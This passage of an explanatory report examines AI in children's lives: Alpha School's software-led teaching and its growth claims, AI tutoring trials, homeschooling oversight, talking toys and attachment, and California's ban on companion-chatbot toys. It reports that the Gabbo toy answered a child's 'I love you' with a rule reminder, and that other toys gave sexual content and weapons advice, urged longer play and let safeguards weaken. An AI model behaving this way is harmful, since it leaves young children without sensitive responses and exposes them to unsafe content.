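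Finally, he needs practice with other people. Work, marriage and belonging to a church or political party involve cooperating with people one didn't choose and sometimes losing an argument to them. Classmates also show a child how other families live, which his parents can't easily do. Ordinary schools provide this unevenly, and a pupil can spend twelve years in crowded classrooms without learning to write well or making a close friend. So, as with the toy in case A, the fair comparison is with the school the child would otherwise attend.

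### Alpha School's day

The best-known AI-first school is Alpha School, an American private school chain. MacKenzie Price co-founded it in Austin, Texas, in 2014 after her daughter complained of being bored in second grade. The education writer Natalie Wexler, who visited the Austin campus in October 2026, reports that it began as a sort of homeschooling cooperative that taught with existing apps. The technology billionaire Joe Liemandt later invested a billion dollars in it and became its principal.

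*What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes the timetable. Pupils start just before nine with a group activity about a life skill. They then put on headsets and work at laptops for four half-hour sessions, in maths, science, social studies and language, followed by 20 minutes on things like test-taking. They spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as communication and managing money. They have no textbooks and, officially, no homework.

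Alpha's software, TimeBack, is less like a chatbot than the term "AI tutor" suggests. According to the company's account in CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students*, the software sets lessons, tests pupils, and returns to earlier material when a pupil keeps making the same kind of mistake, without supplying answers or drawing on the open internet. Some lessons come from other companies' apps, such as IXL. Evidence about chatbots therefore only partly applies to Alpha.

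The adults in Alpha's classrooms, called guides, encourage pupils and lead workshops but don't plan lessons or grade homework, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day*. Only about a third of guides had training or a degree in education, according to an analysis by the National Education Policy Center, a research group at the University of Colorado, cited by CBS News. Alpha pays guides at least $100,000 to start and also rewards pupils, sometimes in cash.

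Tuition at Alpha's schools ranges from $10,000 a year in Brownsville, which is in one of the poorest school districts in the country, to $75,000 elsewhere. Arshad cites a *New York Times* estimate that the schools have about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses. Another 2,600 pupils in public schools in Texas and South Carolina use Alpha's software. Houston is trying it in two schools. The superintendent told the *Times* that pupils there spent longer on the apps than planned and lost time for other activities.

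Alpha gives children more practice with other people than a tutor at home would, since they spend their afternoons in groups. It is harder to tell how much they know. In *The Alpha School Debate*, written before her visit, Wexler argues that software suits maths because each step builds on the last, whereas history and literature have no such fixed order. The test scores Alpha advertises cover maths, reading, science and sometimes writing, so outsiders can't tell how much history its pupils learn. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, told the *Times* that fitting academic work into two hours a day would sacrifice both breadth and depth. His objection applies as much to Alpha's timetable as to its software, since a school could use the same apps in the morning and have a person teach history after lunch.

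### What families report

Some parents are delighted. Jennifer Gabler, a midwife and former maths teacher in Brownsville, told CNN that her three children had thrived at Alpha since March 2023, after years of homeschooling, and that her youngest had gone "from zero to 100" in reading within four or five weeks. A parent who reviewed the school for the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 estimated that their children were mastering material about three times as fast as others their age. But the same parent doubted that the programme would suit every child, and guessed that it could make a radical difference for 30% to 70% of children.

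Jessica Lopez sent two daughters to the Brownsville campus and withdrew them in 2024. She wrote to Price that the school used apps as the only teachers, gave children too little human support, and led them to work punishing hours to keep up with the software's targets. CNN saw documents from the 2023–24 school year in which about half a dozen families raised similar concerns. Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the campus was then running a part-homeschool model that it has since abandoned, and that the early years do not represent the school today.

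Gabler's and Lopez's children attended the same campus in overlapping years, so the difference may lie partly in the children. We can't tell from these accounts how common either experience is, because parents who have paid a great deal and stayed are likely to be satisfied, and reporters have a reason to seek out those who left. The parents in case B could learn more by counting the hours their son actually works and noticing whether he dreads the next morning's targets.

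### What "2x" means

Alpha's central claim is that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others. It bases this on MAP, a set of standardized tests that millions of American pupils take, usually up to three times a year. MAP scores use one continuous scale, so a school can measure a pupil's growth by subtracting the autumn score from the winter score. A pupil who gains 12 points when similar pupils typically gain 6 over the same months has grown "2x".

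The *New York Times* reviewed Alpha's internal data for autumn 2025 to early 2026 and found that only 42% of pupils had reached 2x in both maths and reading. From kindergarten to eighth grade, about half missed the goal in maths and about a fifth missed it in reading. Pupils who started behind did worse. About a fifth of Alpha's private-school pupils had maths scores at or below the national midpoint in autumn, and 37% of them had met the growth goal by winter.

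An Alpha spokesperson told Wexler that 2x is an average, and that the company doesn't claim every child learns twice as fast in every subject. The average does seem to be high. Five Twelve Thirteen's blog post *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* takes Liemandt's published growth table at face value and calculates an average of about 2.5x in maths. Alpha School advertises 2.6x.

Pupils can average 2x growth or more even if most of them fall short of 2x. Suppose typical growth is 6 points and, in a class of ten, four pupils gain 21 points each and the other six gain 6 each. The class averages 12 points, which is exactly 2x, yet six of the ten have grown no faster than the typical pupil. If the four had gained 16.5 points each and the six had gained 9, the average would be the same, but every pupil would have beaten typical growth. A parent who hears only the average can't tell these classes apart.

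The company's reply is therefore arithmetically correct, but it doesn't fit how Alpha recruits families. Price said in a 2024 promotional video that each pupil gets a personal path that "guarantees success", and the network sets 2x as the goal for individual pupils. Some of those who missed the goal probably did so by chance, though, because older pupils typically gain only about three points between autumn and winter, which is close to the margin of error on a single MAP score.

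**Selective enrolment** can also make an average misleading. Suppose typical growth in a town is again 6 points. Half the children gain 9 points in any ordinary school, because they enjoy a challenge and their parents check their work, and the other half gain 3. A school that admits only the first half will report growth of 9 points, or 1.5x, even if it teaches no better than its neighbours. If its teaching adds 3 points per child, it will report 12 points, or 2x, but the same teaching in a school that took everyone would produce 9 points, or 1.5x.

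Comparing each pupil with others who began with the same score doesn't solve this problem, since two children with equal scores in September may differ in how hard they will work by January. Alpha says it doesn't screen applicants by grades or test scores, but Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, found other filters in its application pages and interviews. Older applicants spend at least one full trial day at the school. They must function "within a typical range of ability and independence" and must not have been expelled or suspended from another school for bad behaviour. Price also looks for children who are "coachable". Meyer has ties to Amplify, a company that sells teaching materials to schools, but the criteria he lists are Alpha's own.

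The rewards also make the test scores harder to interpret. Wexler tells of a girl whose guide promised her an Amazon cart full of pink merchandise if she reached the 90th percentile on the MAP science test. Eight weeks later she reached the 95th. She may well have learned a lot of science, but a child who has been promised a prize will also try harder on the test than children elsewhere who have not.

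Independent researchers could separate these effects by comparing children who won places in a lottery with children who lost. Victor Lee, who studies education at Stanford, told CNN that Alpha refuses to allow independent research. The company replied that it employs its own learning scientists and that its outside critics don't know its methods.

### Decisions by state officials

Charter schools are publicly funded but privately run, and a state body has to approve each one. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at least nine states had rejected Alpha's attempts to open charter schools, and that by March 2026 only Arizona had approved the company. Officials doubted that two hours a day was enough to teach the required subjects and asked what would happen to the role of teachers. In Utah, Alpha's leaders admitted that they hadn't checked the state's curriculum standards before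 applying. Officials in several states noted that Alpha had tried its model mainly on children from affluent families or on scholarship pupils. The Texas State Board of Education rejected the company in summer 2025, although the state's education commissioner had recommended approval.

A year later Alpha was receiving public money in Texas anyway, through a new voucher programme that helps pay for private schooling or homeschooling. The state comptroller, its chief financial officer, runs the programme and checks only whether a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives annual standardized tests. A spokesman said the board's earlier concerns about Alpha were not relevant to those requirements. Price and her husband had given more than $2 million to Texas politicians and campaign groups that helped pass the programme and oversee it.

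The voucher is worth about $10,330 for most pupils in the programme's first year, according to Community Impact (2025). It would cover the fees in Brownsville but only about a quarter of the $40,000 that Alpha charged at its most expensive Texas campuses. Outside Brownsville, it mostly helps families who can already pay the rest.

The closest thing to a test of Alpha's model without its admissions filters is Unbound Academy, an Arizona charter school set up by Alpha's founders. It opened in autumn 2025 and is free to local children. Its application forecast that 60% of pupils would be proficient in maths after a year and 65% in English. Preliminary state results were 10% and 28%, against state averages of 34% and 42%. Meyer concedes that the pupils may have arrived further behind than the founders expected. Proficiency also measures how much a child knows in spring, not how much she learned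 that year, so pupils could have learned quickly and still fallen short. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the company's forecasts than against its software.

A similar thing happened at Texas Preparatory School, a failing charter school in Austin that adopted Alpha's software. An Alpha leader told state officials that the share of pupils passing state exams had risen to 50% or 60%. The Texas Tribune checked the published results and found that it had risen from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level had fallen from 10% to zero. The school was already facing closure, which probably made things harder for its pupils. The public could discover the discrepancy only because charter schools have to take state tests and the state publishes the results.

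### Controlled trials of AI tutoring

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which pupils get the software, so the groups should be similar in motivation and family income. They usually report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that people cite most often against AI in schools. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed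 hints rather than simply handing over solutions. A comparison group used neither.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, apparently because they had used it as a crutch. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this loss, but its users also lost the advantage they had in practice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

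The World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), had a much better result. It offered after-school English sessions to pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pairs on task. After six weeks, pupils who had won places by lottery scored 0.31 SD higher on the final assessment than those who had not, and 0.23 SD higher in English, the main outcome. They also scored 0.21 SD higher in their regular end-of-year English exam.

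But the pupils who got places also had up to 18 more hours of supervised English than those who didn't, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot added to what a teacher, a quiet room and the extra time would have achieved. All the pupils had volunteered, and the gains were larger for those who already did well at school.

AI can also help human teachers. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave half of 783 online maths tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say when a child made a mistake. About 1,000 American pupils in grades 3 to 6 took part between March and May 2024. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year with the assistant would raise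 scores on MAP, the test Alpha bases its claims on, by 0.024 SD, a gain too small for parents to notice.

In Britain, Google and the maths platform Eedi tested a model called LearnLM on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in May and June 2025. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils helped by LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those given only written hints. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors could easily be chance, since the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. A human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters without changes. Tutors most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the child had lost patience.

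| Trial | Pupils | Model and date | What the humans did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkey, grades 9–11 | GPT-4, 2023 | Taught the regular classes | 17% lower without AI after unrestricted use, little change with safeguards |
| De Simone and colleagues | Nigeria, about 15 | GPT-4, 2024 | Guided each session | 0.23 SD higher in English |
| Wang and colleagues | US, grades 3–6 | Tutor's assistant, 2024 | Did the tutoring | 4 points more likely to master a topic |
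| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | UK, 13–15 | LearnLM, 2025 | Checked every message | 5.5 points better than human tutors, possibly by chance |

Few of the newer trials with school pupils resemble Alpha. Contractor and Reyes (2026) survey several of them in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) studied reading comprehension in secondary schools and found that pupils who had to take notes while using AI later scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave high-school pupils in a Python course an AI tutor and varied only whether it adapted the order and difficulty of the problems to each pupil, so their trial can show whether adapting lessons helps but not whether an AI tutor teaches better than a person. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes randomised trials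 of Medly, which coaches British pupils on written answers to science questions for the GCSE, the exam they take at about 16. The paper calls evidence on such tools in ordinary school science comparatively sparse.

Every trial in the table used models that companies have since replaced. Current models make fewer mistakes in school maths, which should make a carefully designed tutor better. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that 13 AI tutors, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced learning gains equal to those from human tutoring. However, it tested people on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and they needed much less encouragement than a nine-year-old would. The harm that Bastani and colleagues found is less likely to fade with better models, because it came from pupils letting the software think for them, and a chatbot that is nearly always right is even more tempting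 to rely on.

More importantly for case B, all of these trials with school pupils kept teachers or human tutors, and the longest in the table lasted about seven weeks. They support adding a well-designed AI tutor to a school, but provide almost no evidence about replacing teachers for years.

### The loss of unaided skill

Contractor and Reyes tried to find out why AI sometimes helps and sometimes harms learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half of the students were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. The students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second.

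The researchers read the chats and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. Most had asked it to explain things, and they tended to keep their advantage. About 9% of those who used it had it do the work. Their essays were by far the best on the day, but a week later, writing without AI, they did no better than students who had never used it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the students chose how to use AI and the group that delegated was tiny. It agrees with four of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which people did better on later tests if the researchers had pushed them to use AI as a tutor.

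Outside a laboratory, students can also use AI to finish sooner. Arshad cites a study of 26,811 secondary pupils in central China in which homework scores rose 18% after pupils started using generative AI. Contractor and Reyes describe work by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which Chinese secondary pupils who used AI lost marks in exams. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as everyone else scored just as well.

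*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. This observational study compared problems that students could easily hand over to a chatbot with problems that they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It linked generative AI to less study time and less learning. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, according to FutureEd, but it concerns ordinary homework, where pupils are free to use a chatbot.

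For a child learning at home, supervision may therefore matter more than the choice of tutor. Even if the tutor in case B refused to give answers, as TimeBack does, the boy could photograph each problem and send it to a chatbot on his mother's phone. Regular work with pencil and paper, away from both devices, would reveal this even if his marks from the tutor were good.

### Homeschooling and who would notice

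Parents can also teach their children at home without teachers by subscribing to a learning platform such as IXL, which offers maths, language arts, science and social studies for each grade, and supervising the child themselves. Alpha sells an at-home version of its programme, Alpha Anywhere, according to Particle News. A general chatbot can also explain mistakes and mark essays. Every American state allows homeschooling, so few parents need an exemption like the one in *Yoder*.

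US states differ widely in what they require of homeschooling parents. Texas treats a homeschool as a private school. In *Texas Education Agency v. Leeper* (1994), its supreme court required parents to genuinely teach reading, spelling, grammar, maths and good citizenship, and accepted material on an electronic screen as part of the curriculum. Texas doesn't make parents register or test the child. Idaho and Oklahoma don't require parents to give notice that they are homeschooling either.

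Pennsylvania and New York have some of the strictest homeschooling laws in the United States. Pennsylvania parents file a sworn statement with the school district and keep a portfolio of the child's work. A qualified evaluator, such as a certified teacher, reviews the portfolio and interviews the child every year. New York parents send the district a plan of instruction, quarterly reports and an annual assessment. If a child scores too low and hasn't made a year's progress, the district can put the programme on probation and require a plan for improvement.

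| Arrangement | Check before the child starts | Testing | Who outside the family sees a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter school in Arizona | State board approves the school | State tests | Officials and the public |
| Private school with a Texas voucher | Comptroller applies four criteria | Annual standardized test | The school, which need not publish results |
| Homeschool in Texas | None | None required | Nobody |
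| Homeschool in Pennsylvania | District receives a sworn statement | Grades 3, 5 and 8 | An evaluator who meets the child |
| Homeschool in New York | District reviews the plan | Annual assessment, including standardized tests in many years | The district |

The homeschooling rules don't mention AI, but AI changes how well they work. A parent who teaches her son fractions can see when he is lost. If software teaches him, she may only see a dashboard, and the company that makes it loses a customer if she decides the lessons aren't working. She may also be less able to judge the lessons than a parent who prepares them. In a state like Texas, a nine-year-old could fall two years behind in writing while the dashboard showed steady progress, and no official would have a reason to ask.

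Strict rules also have drawbacks. Testing every homeschooled child takes up parents' and officials' time, and most of these families are doing a decent job. A standardized test wouldn't show whether the child knows any history or has friends. Pennsylvania's interview is probably the most useful check for a child with an AI tutor, because a teacher who talks to him for half an hour about a book he has read can find out things that neither the software nor a test measures. Parents in any state could arrange the same thing by asking a retired teacher to read their child's work once a term and talk to him about it.

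At nine, the boy can say that he's bored or lonely, but he is unlikely to report that his writing is behind, because he has little idea how well he should be writing unless he sees what other nine-year-olds write.

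## Talking toys and attachment in early childhood

The parents in case A bought a plush toy to keep their four-year-old daughter company while they work. Critics of such toys often fear that a child will bond with the toy instead of with the people who look after her. Psychologists have studied young children's bonds with their carers since the 1950s, and their work helps to explain what it would mean for a toy to take a carer's place and how to tell whether that has happened.

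### What attachment is

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, argued that babies are born with a tendency to stay close to someone who protects them. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, describe his idea as a control system, rather like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether her protector is within reach. If she is tired, ill, hurt or alarmed, or if the protector goes away, she cries, clings or follows until she feels safe again. Then she goes off to explore. Researchers call the protector a safe haven when the child returns in distress, and a secure base when she sets out to explore.

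The psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, devised a procedure for observing this, called the Strange Situation. A parent takes a child of about one into an unfamiliar room with toys, then twice leaves for a few minutes and returns. Observers watch how freely the child explores while the parent is there and how easily the parent comforts the child after returning. Ainsworth thought that securely attached children had sensitive carers, who noticed the child's signals, understood them and responded promptly and appropriately. Later studies confirmed the link but found it modest, so a parent who often misjudges a cry can still have a securely attached child.

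Babies usually begin to prefer particular people in the second half of their first year. Many become attached to several people, such as both parents and a grandmother, and they don't simply choose whoever is there most. Khan and Blagrove note that in the first long-term study of how attachments form, babies did not reliably prefer the person who did most of their routine care.

Ainsworth also distinguished attachment from other emotional bonds. All such bonds last, matter to the person, and are with a particular individual whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to be near that individual and is distressed by an unwanted separation. Ainsworth counted a bond as attachment only if the person also looks to the other for security and comfort. For example, a child may miss her best friend badly but not go to him for comfort when she cuts her knee.

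A favourite blanket or teddy bear comes close to meeting this definition. Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg found in 1975 that young children attached to a blanket explored an unfamiliar room about as readily with the blanket as other children did with their mothers. But a blanket can't notice that a child is ill, and she doesn't learn from it how other people will treat her when she needs help.

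A child makes up everything a pretend friend does. Many young children have one, and most know that it isn't real. Children have less control over a toy built on a language model. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 American children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys. They mostly gave the toys kind personalities and supportive roles. When a toy's behavior didn't match, they usually corrected it and tested it again, and few went back to change its settings.

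A child can also love a television character who doesn't know that she exists, a one-sided bond that psychologists call parasocial. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026) treats children's relationships with conversational AI as an extension of these bonds rather than something wholly new. The bond with a toy is still one-sided in that the toy has no stake in the child's welfare, but this is much harder for her to see when the toy uses her name and mentions yesterday's conversation.

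### What a toy would have to do

The toy would be an attachment figure only if the girl went to it for comfort when she was hurt or frightened, calmed down with it, and explored more confidently when it was near. She would also have to prefer it to a matched alternative, such as an identical toy running the same software. Khan and Blagrove argue that liking a robot, trusting it or using it for many hours establishes none of this. They agree with earlier reviewers that no human–robot relationship so far qualifies as attachment, though few researchers have tested for it.

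A toy could displace a parent without meeting any of these conditions. If the girl tells the toy that she is sad, her father may never find out. If it occupies her so well that she stops calling for her parents, they have fewer chances to respond to her. Television can also occupy a child this way, but it doesn't invite her to confide in it.

A four-year-old has normally formed her main attachments already, and an hour a day with a toy is unlikely to undo them. The risk is greater for a baby, whose preferences are still forming, and for a child whose parents are already seldom available. Researchers could test whether a toy displaces conversation with people by lending it to families, then taking it away, and recording how much the child talks to others in each period. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a home study of autistic children and a social robot, argues for this kind of comparison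 because a child's enthusiasm for a robot doesn't show that any benefit carries over to human relationships.

### The Cambridge study of Gabbo

In March 2026 researchers at the University of Cambridge published the initial report of AI in the Early Years, a project on generative AI toys and children up to the age of five. The project focused on highly disadvantaged areas. Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and their colleagues surveyed early-years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the American company Curio, and interviewed each child and a parent afterwards.

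The children often struggled to hold a conversation with Gabbo, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The toy sometimes talked through their interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. It was also bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open it and changed the subject. In the Journal of Medical Internet Research news feature *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, Spichak (2026) adds that when a child told the toy to go to sleep, it answered that it didn't sleep. An adult or another child would usually have played along.

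Its responses to feelings were worse. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard him, told him not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it asked the child to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". By Ainsworth's standard of sensitive response, the toy misinterpreted the first child's signal and gave the second an answer that a five-year-old could not use. Goodacre worried that children who confide in such a toy might get no comfort from it or from an adult.

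The two failures have different causes. Better speech recognition would probably prevent the reply to the sad child. The reply to "I love you" came from a safeguard, and Gibson called it a possible case of "overcompensation" in Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026). She suggested that the toy could call the remark sweet, explain that it is only a toy and has no feelings like the child's, and offer a hug, but she wanted to try this with families before recommending it. Such an answer would be kinder, but a toy that always answers kindly also gives a child more reason to confide in it. Improving the model may therefore reduce the failures the researchers recorded while increasing the risk of displacement.

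Most parents and educators also thought that AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, on the consultation with people who work in the early years, reports that they thought the toys might have a role in language but were inappropriate as friends. They also worried that only better-off families could afford any benefits.

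One "friendly reminder" to a five-year-old is enough to show that a failure happens, but a study of this size can't show how often such failures occur or whether they matter a month later. Each child met one toy briefly, with a parent and researchers nearby. The children hugged and kissed Gabbo, but children also hug and kiss ordinary bears, and Goodacre accepted that these reactions might reflect vivid imaginations. The researchers would have needed a comparison with a silent toy to isolate the effect of the talking. Because these were early encounters, novelty may also have made the children more excited or more frustrated than they would be at home after several weeks.

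### Other studies of children and talking machines

Research from before language models suggests that young children treat a responsive machine differently from a stuffed animal, even when they describe the two similarly. In a 2006 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues watched 80 preschoolers play with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. The children answered questions about the two in much the same way, but they were more often wary of AIBO or tried to get it to respond, and they more often pretended that the stuffed dog was acting on its own. If this holds for talking toys, a bear that speaks may leave a child with less pretending to do, even when it accepts an imaginary present.

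The evidence on language is more encouraging for the parents in case A, who hope the toy will help their daughter talk. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 6 learned about as much from a robot as from an adult or a tablet over two sessions, and much preferred the robot. In another, pre-kindergarten children made greater gains in storytelling and word recognition over two months with a robot than with a tablet programme. Antony and colleagues also built a storytelling robot on a language model, let parents choose the words it taught, and placed it in the homes of ten children for eight days. They report initial evidence that it helped. The researchers designed all these robots to teach, whereas a companion toy may spend a morning chatting aimlessly. Good results from a few sessions also tell us little about a toy that replaces conversation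 with people. In Spichak's article, Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who studies early language, compares a carer's talk to milk for the brain. Spichak adds that it is unclear whether an AI toy can nurture a child in the same way.

Older children test the limits of talking toys. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children asked for the toys' names, birthdays and phone numbers, and one hugged a toy after it named its favourite number. They grew annoyed when the toys wouldn't stop talking. A toy would shut down only at the phrase "go to sleep", and a boy who had tried "go to bed" and similar phrases complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Some children shouted at the toys, shook them or banged them on the head. An eleven-year-old who does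 this is partly experimenting, but a four-year-old may be less able to work out why a toy they see as a friend has stopped listening.

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), children often bonded with a home robot within a week. One father wanted the effects of breaking that bond to be known before any family kept a robot for a year. His concern is sensible because a company can withdraw the product, but a week of fondness is not attachment in Ainsworth's sense. Some teenagers become strongly attached to companion chatbots, though *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cautions against applying findings about teenagers directly to younger children.

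There is very little direct evidence about the age group in case A. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under among 346 search results. It found little or nothing on the toys' effects on development or mental health. According to Spichak, all seven studies date from 2019 to 2022, before companies began putting today's language models into toys, and only one of the toys is on sale. Meanwhile, an estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025.

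### Safety tests

Toy regulators have long tested for choking hazards and poisonous materials, but most published tests of what AI toys say come from consumer and advocacy groups. Common Sense Media, for example, judged 27% of outputs inappropriate in its tests. Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, lists findings of sexually explicit conversation, advice on where to find matches or knives, and features that encourage longer use. Padilla was promoting a bill, but other accounts agree with much of this. Dangol and colleagues report that independent evaluations found that safeguards can weaken during long conversations and that some toys urge children to keep playing. Spichak reports that some AI toys have faced recalls over sexual conversations with minors. He also describes Miiloo toys, built on a Chinese language model, that scold a child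 for asking why China's president looks like Winnie the Pooh.

A ten-minute check in a shop would miss a safeguard that fails after an hour. Researchers have begun to build better tests for the underlying models. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) lists several, including KORA, which simulates multi-turn conversations with children of different ages. These tests could screen out some bad models, but a simulated child who types "I'm sad" would not have revealed Gabbo's failure, which began with a microphone and a three-year-old's pronunciation. A useful test has to use the finished toy and, at some point, real children.

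### California's ban

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, which bans toys containing companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. Under California's usual rule for new statutes, the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December, *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) still described the ban as yet to begin. The Assembly had passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office, which says the four years are meant to give lawmakers time to write safety rules.

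The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or possessing one with intent to sell it. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes some video-game characters, as well as stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

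The National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can't avoid the ban by adding content filters, parental controls or session limits, or by having its toy tested or certified. It has to change the product so that it no longer contains a companion chatbot. A plush toy that plays rhyming games and remembers nothing between sessions may well be legal, although no court has yet confirmed this.

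The legislature treated apps differently. Newsom signed SB 1119 on the same day, and it allows companion chatbots directed at children to stay on the market. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026), from July 2027 operators will need procedures for responding to children at risk of self-harm, and in January 2029 annual risk assessments and independent audits will begin. A Californian company may therefore offer a child a companion on a tablet but not inside a toy bear. One reason to be stricter about toys is that buyers choose them for younger children, who hug them and take them to bed, although a four-year-old can use a tablet too.

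### A ban or a certificate

Supporters of a ban can point out that certification needs a standard, and nobody yet knows what a safe friendship between a small child and a machine would look like. Testers can count a toy's sexual remarks, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether a child will confide less in her mother next year. If the friendship itself causes the harm, filters won't prevent it. A certificate would also have to lapse whenever the company changed the toy's AI model. Supporters can also argue that a small child loses little by waiting until 2031 for such a toy.

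Opponents can reply that a ban makes the missing evidence harder to collect. SB 867 exempts bots used only for internal research, but it is unclear whether that would cover a university that sends talking bears home with families. The law also applies the same rule to fifteen-year-olds and toddlers, and it may block products that could help some children, such as a robot that a nervous reader can practise with. Parents who want a companion for their child may instead use a general chatbot that was not designed for young children.

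The Cambridge researchers recommended regulation rather than a ban, including new safety marks, clearer privacy policies and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the charity that supported the study, also asks the companies that supply language models to restrict which toy makers can use them. Goodacre told Spichak that packaging should name the underlying model and describe its training data and safeguards, much as food packaging lists nutrients. Such a label would help careful parents rule out the worst products, but knowing which model a toy uses won't tell them how it will answer a child who says he is sad. A mandatory certificate would protect children better, because the certifier could refuse a toy that tells children it loves them.

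Labels alone would probably change little for the parents in case A, who already know that the toy talks. But a label might persuade them to choose a better toy or to keep it in the kitchen where they can hear it, as the Cambridge researchers advise.

Under California's law, the parents could no longer buy the toy if it remembers past conversations and behaves as a friend. They could keep one they already owned, but they couldn't legally sell it second-hand. Without the toy, their daughter would lose a companion that sometimes misunderstands her, and her parents would still need someone to look after her.

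A certificate that followed the Cambridge recommendations would probably exclude the toy as well. It might allow a toy that played word games, stopped when she asked, and told her to find a grown-up when she was upset. California would probably allow that toy too, if it couldn't sustain a relationship. For a four-year-old, the ban and a strict certificate would therefore allow nearly the same toys. The main difference is that a certificate would let a company sell a companion once it convinced the certifier that the friendship was harmless, which neither of them can know at present. That is a good reason to prefer the ban for companion toys at her age, and a weaker one at fifteen.

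Neither rule limits how long she plays. If her parents left her with a certified word-game toy from nine until noon every day, she would still have no one with her who could notice if she was getting ill.

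## Companion chatbots, lawsuits and new laws

California's ban on AI toys doesn't cover the companion app that the fourteen-year-old in case C uses most evenings. Her parents allowed the app, a company designed it, and the state lets the company offer it to her. If it harmed her, somebody would have to decide how much responsibility each of them bore. Families and state officials are now asking American courts to make such decisions, in several cases after a teenager's death. None of the cases below has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a child's death, so most of what the public knows about them comes from one side's allegations.

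### Garcia v. Character Technologies

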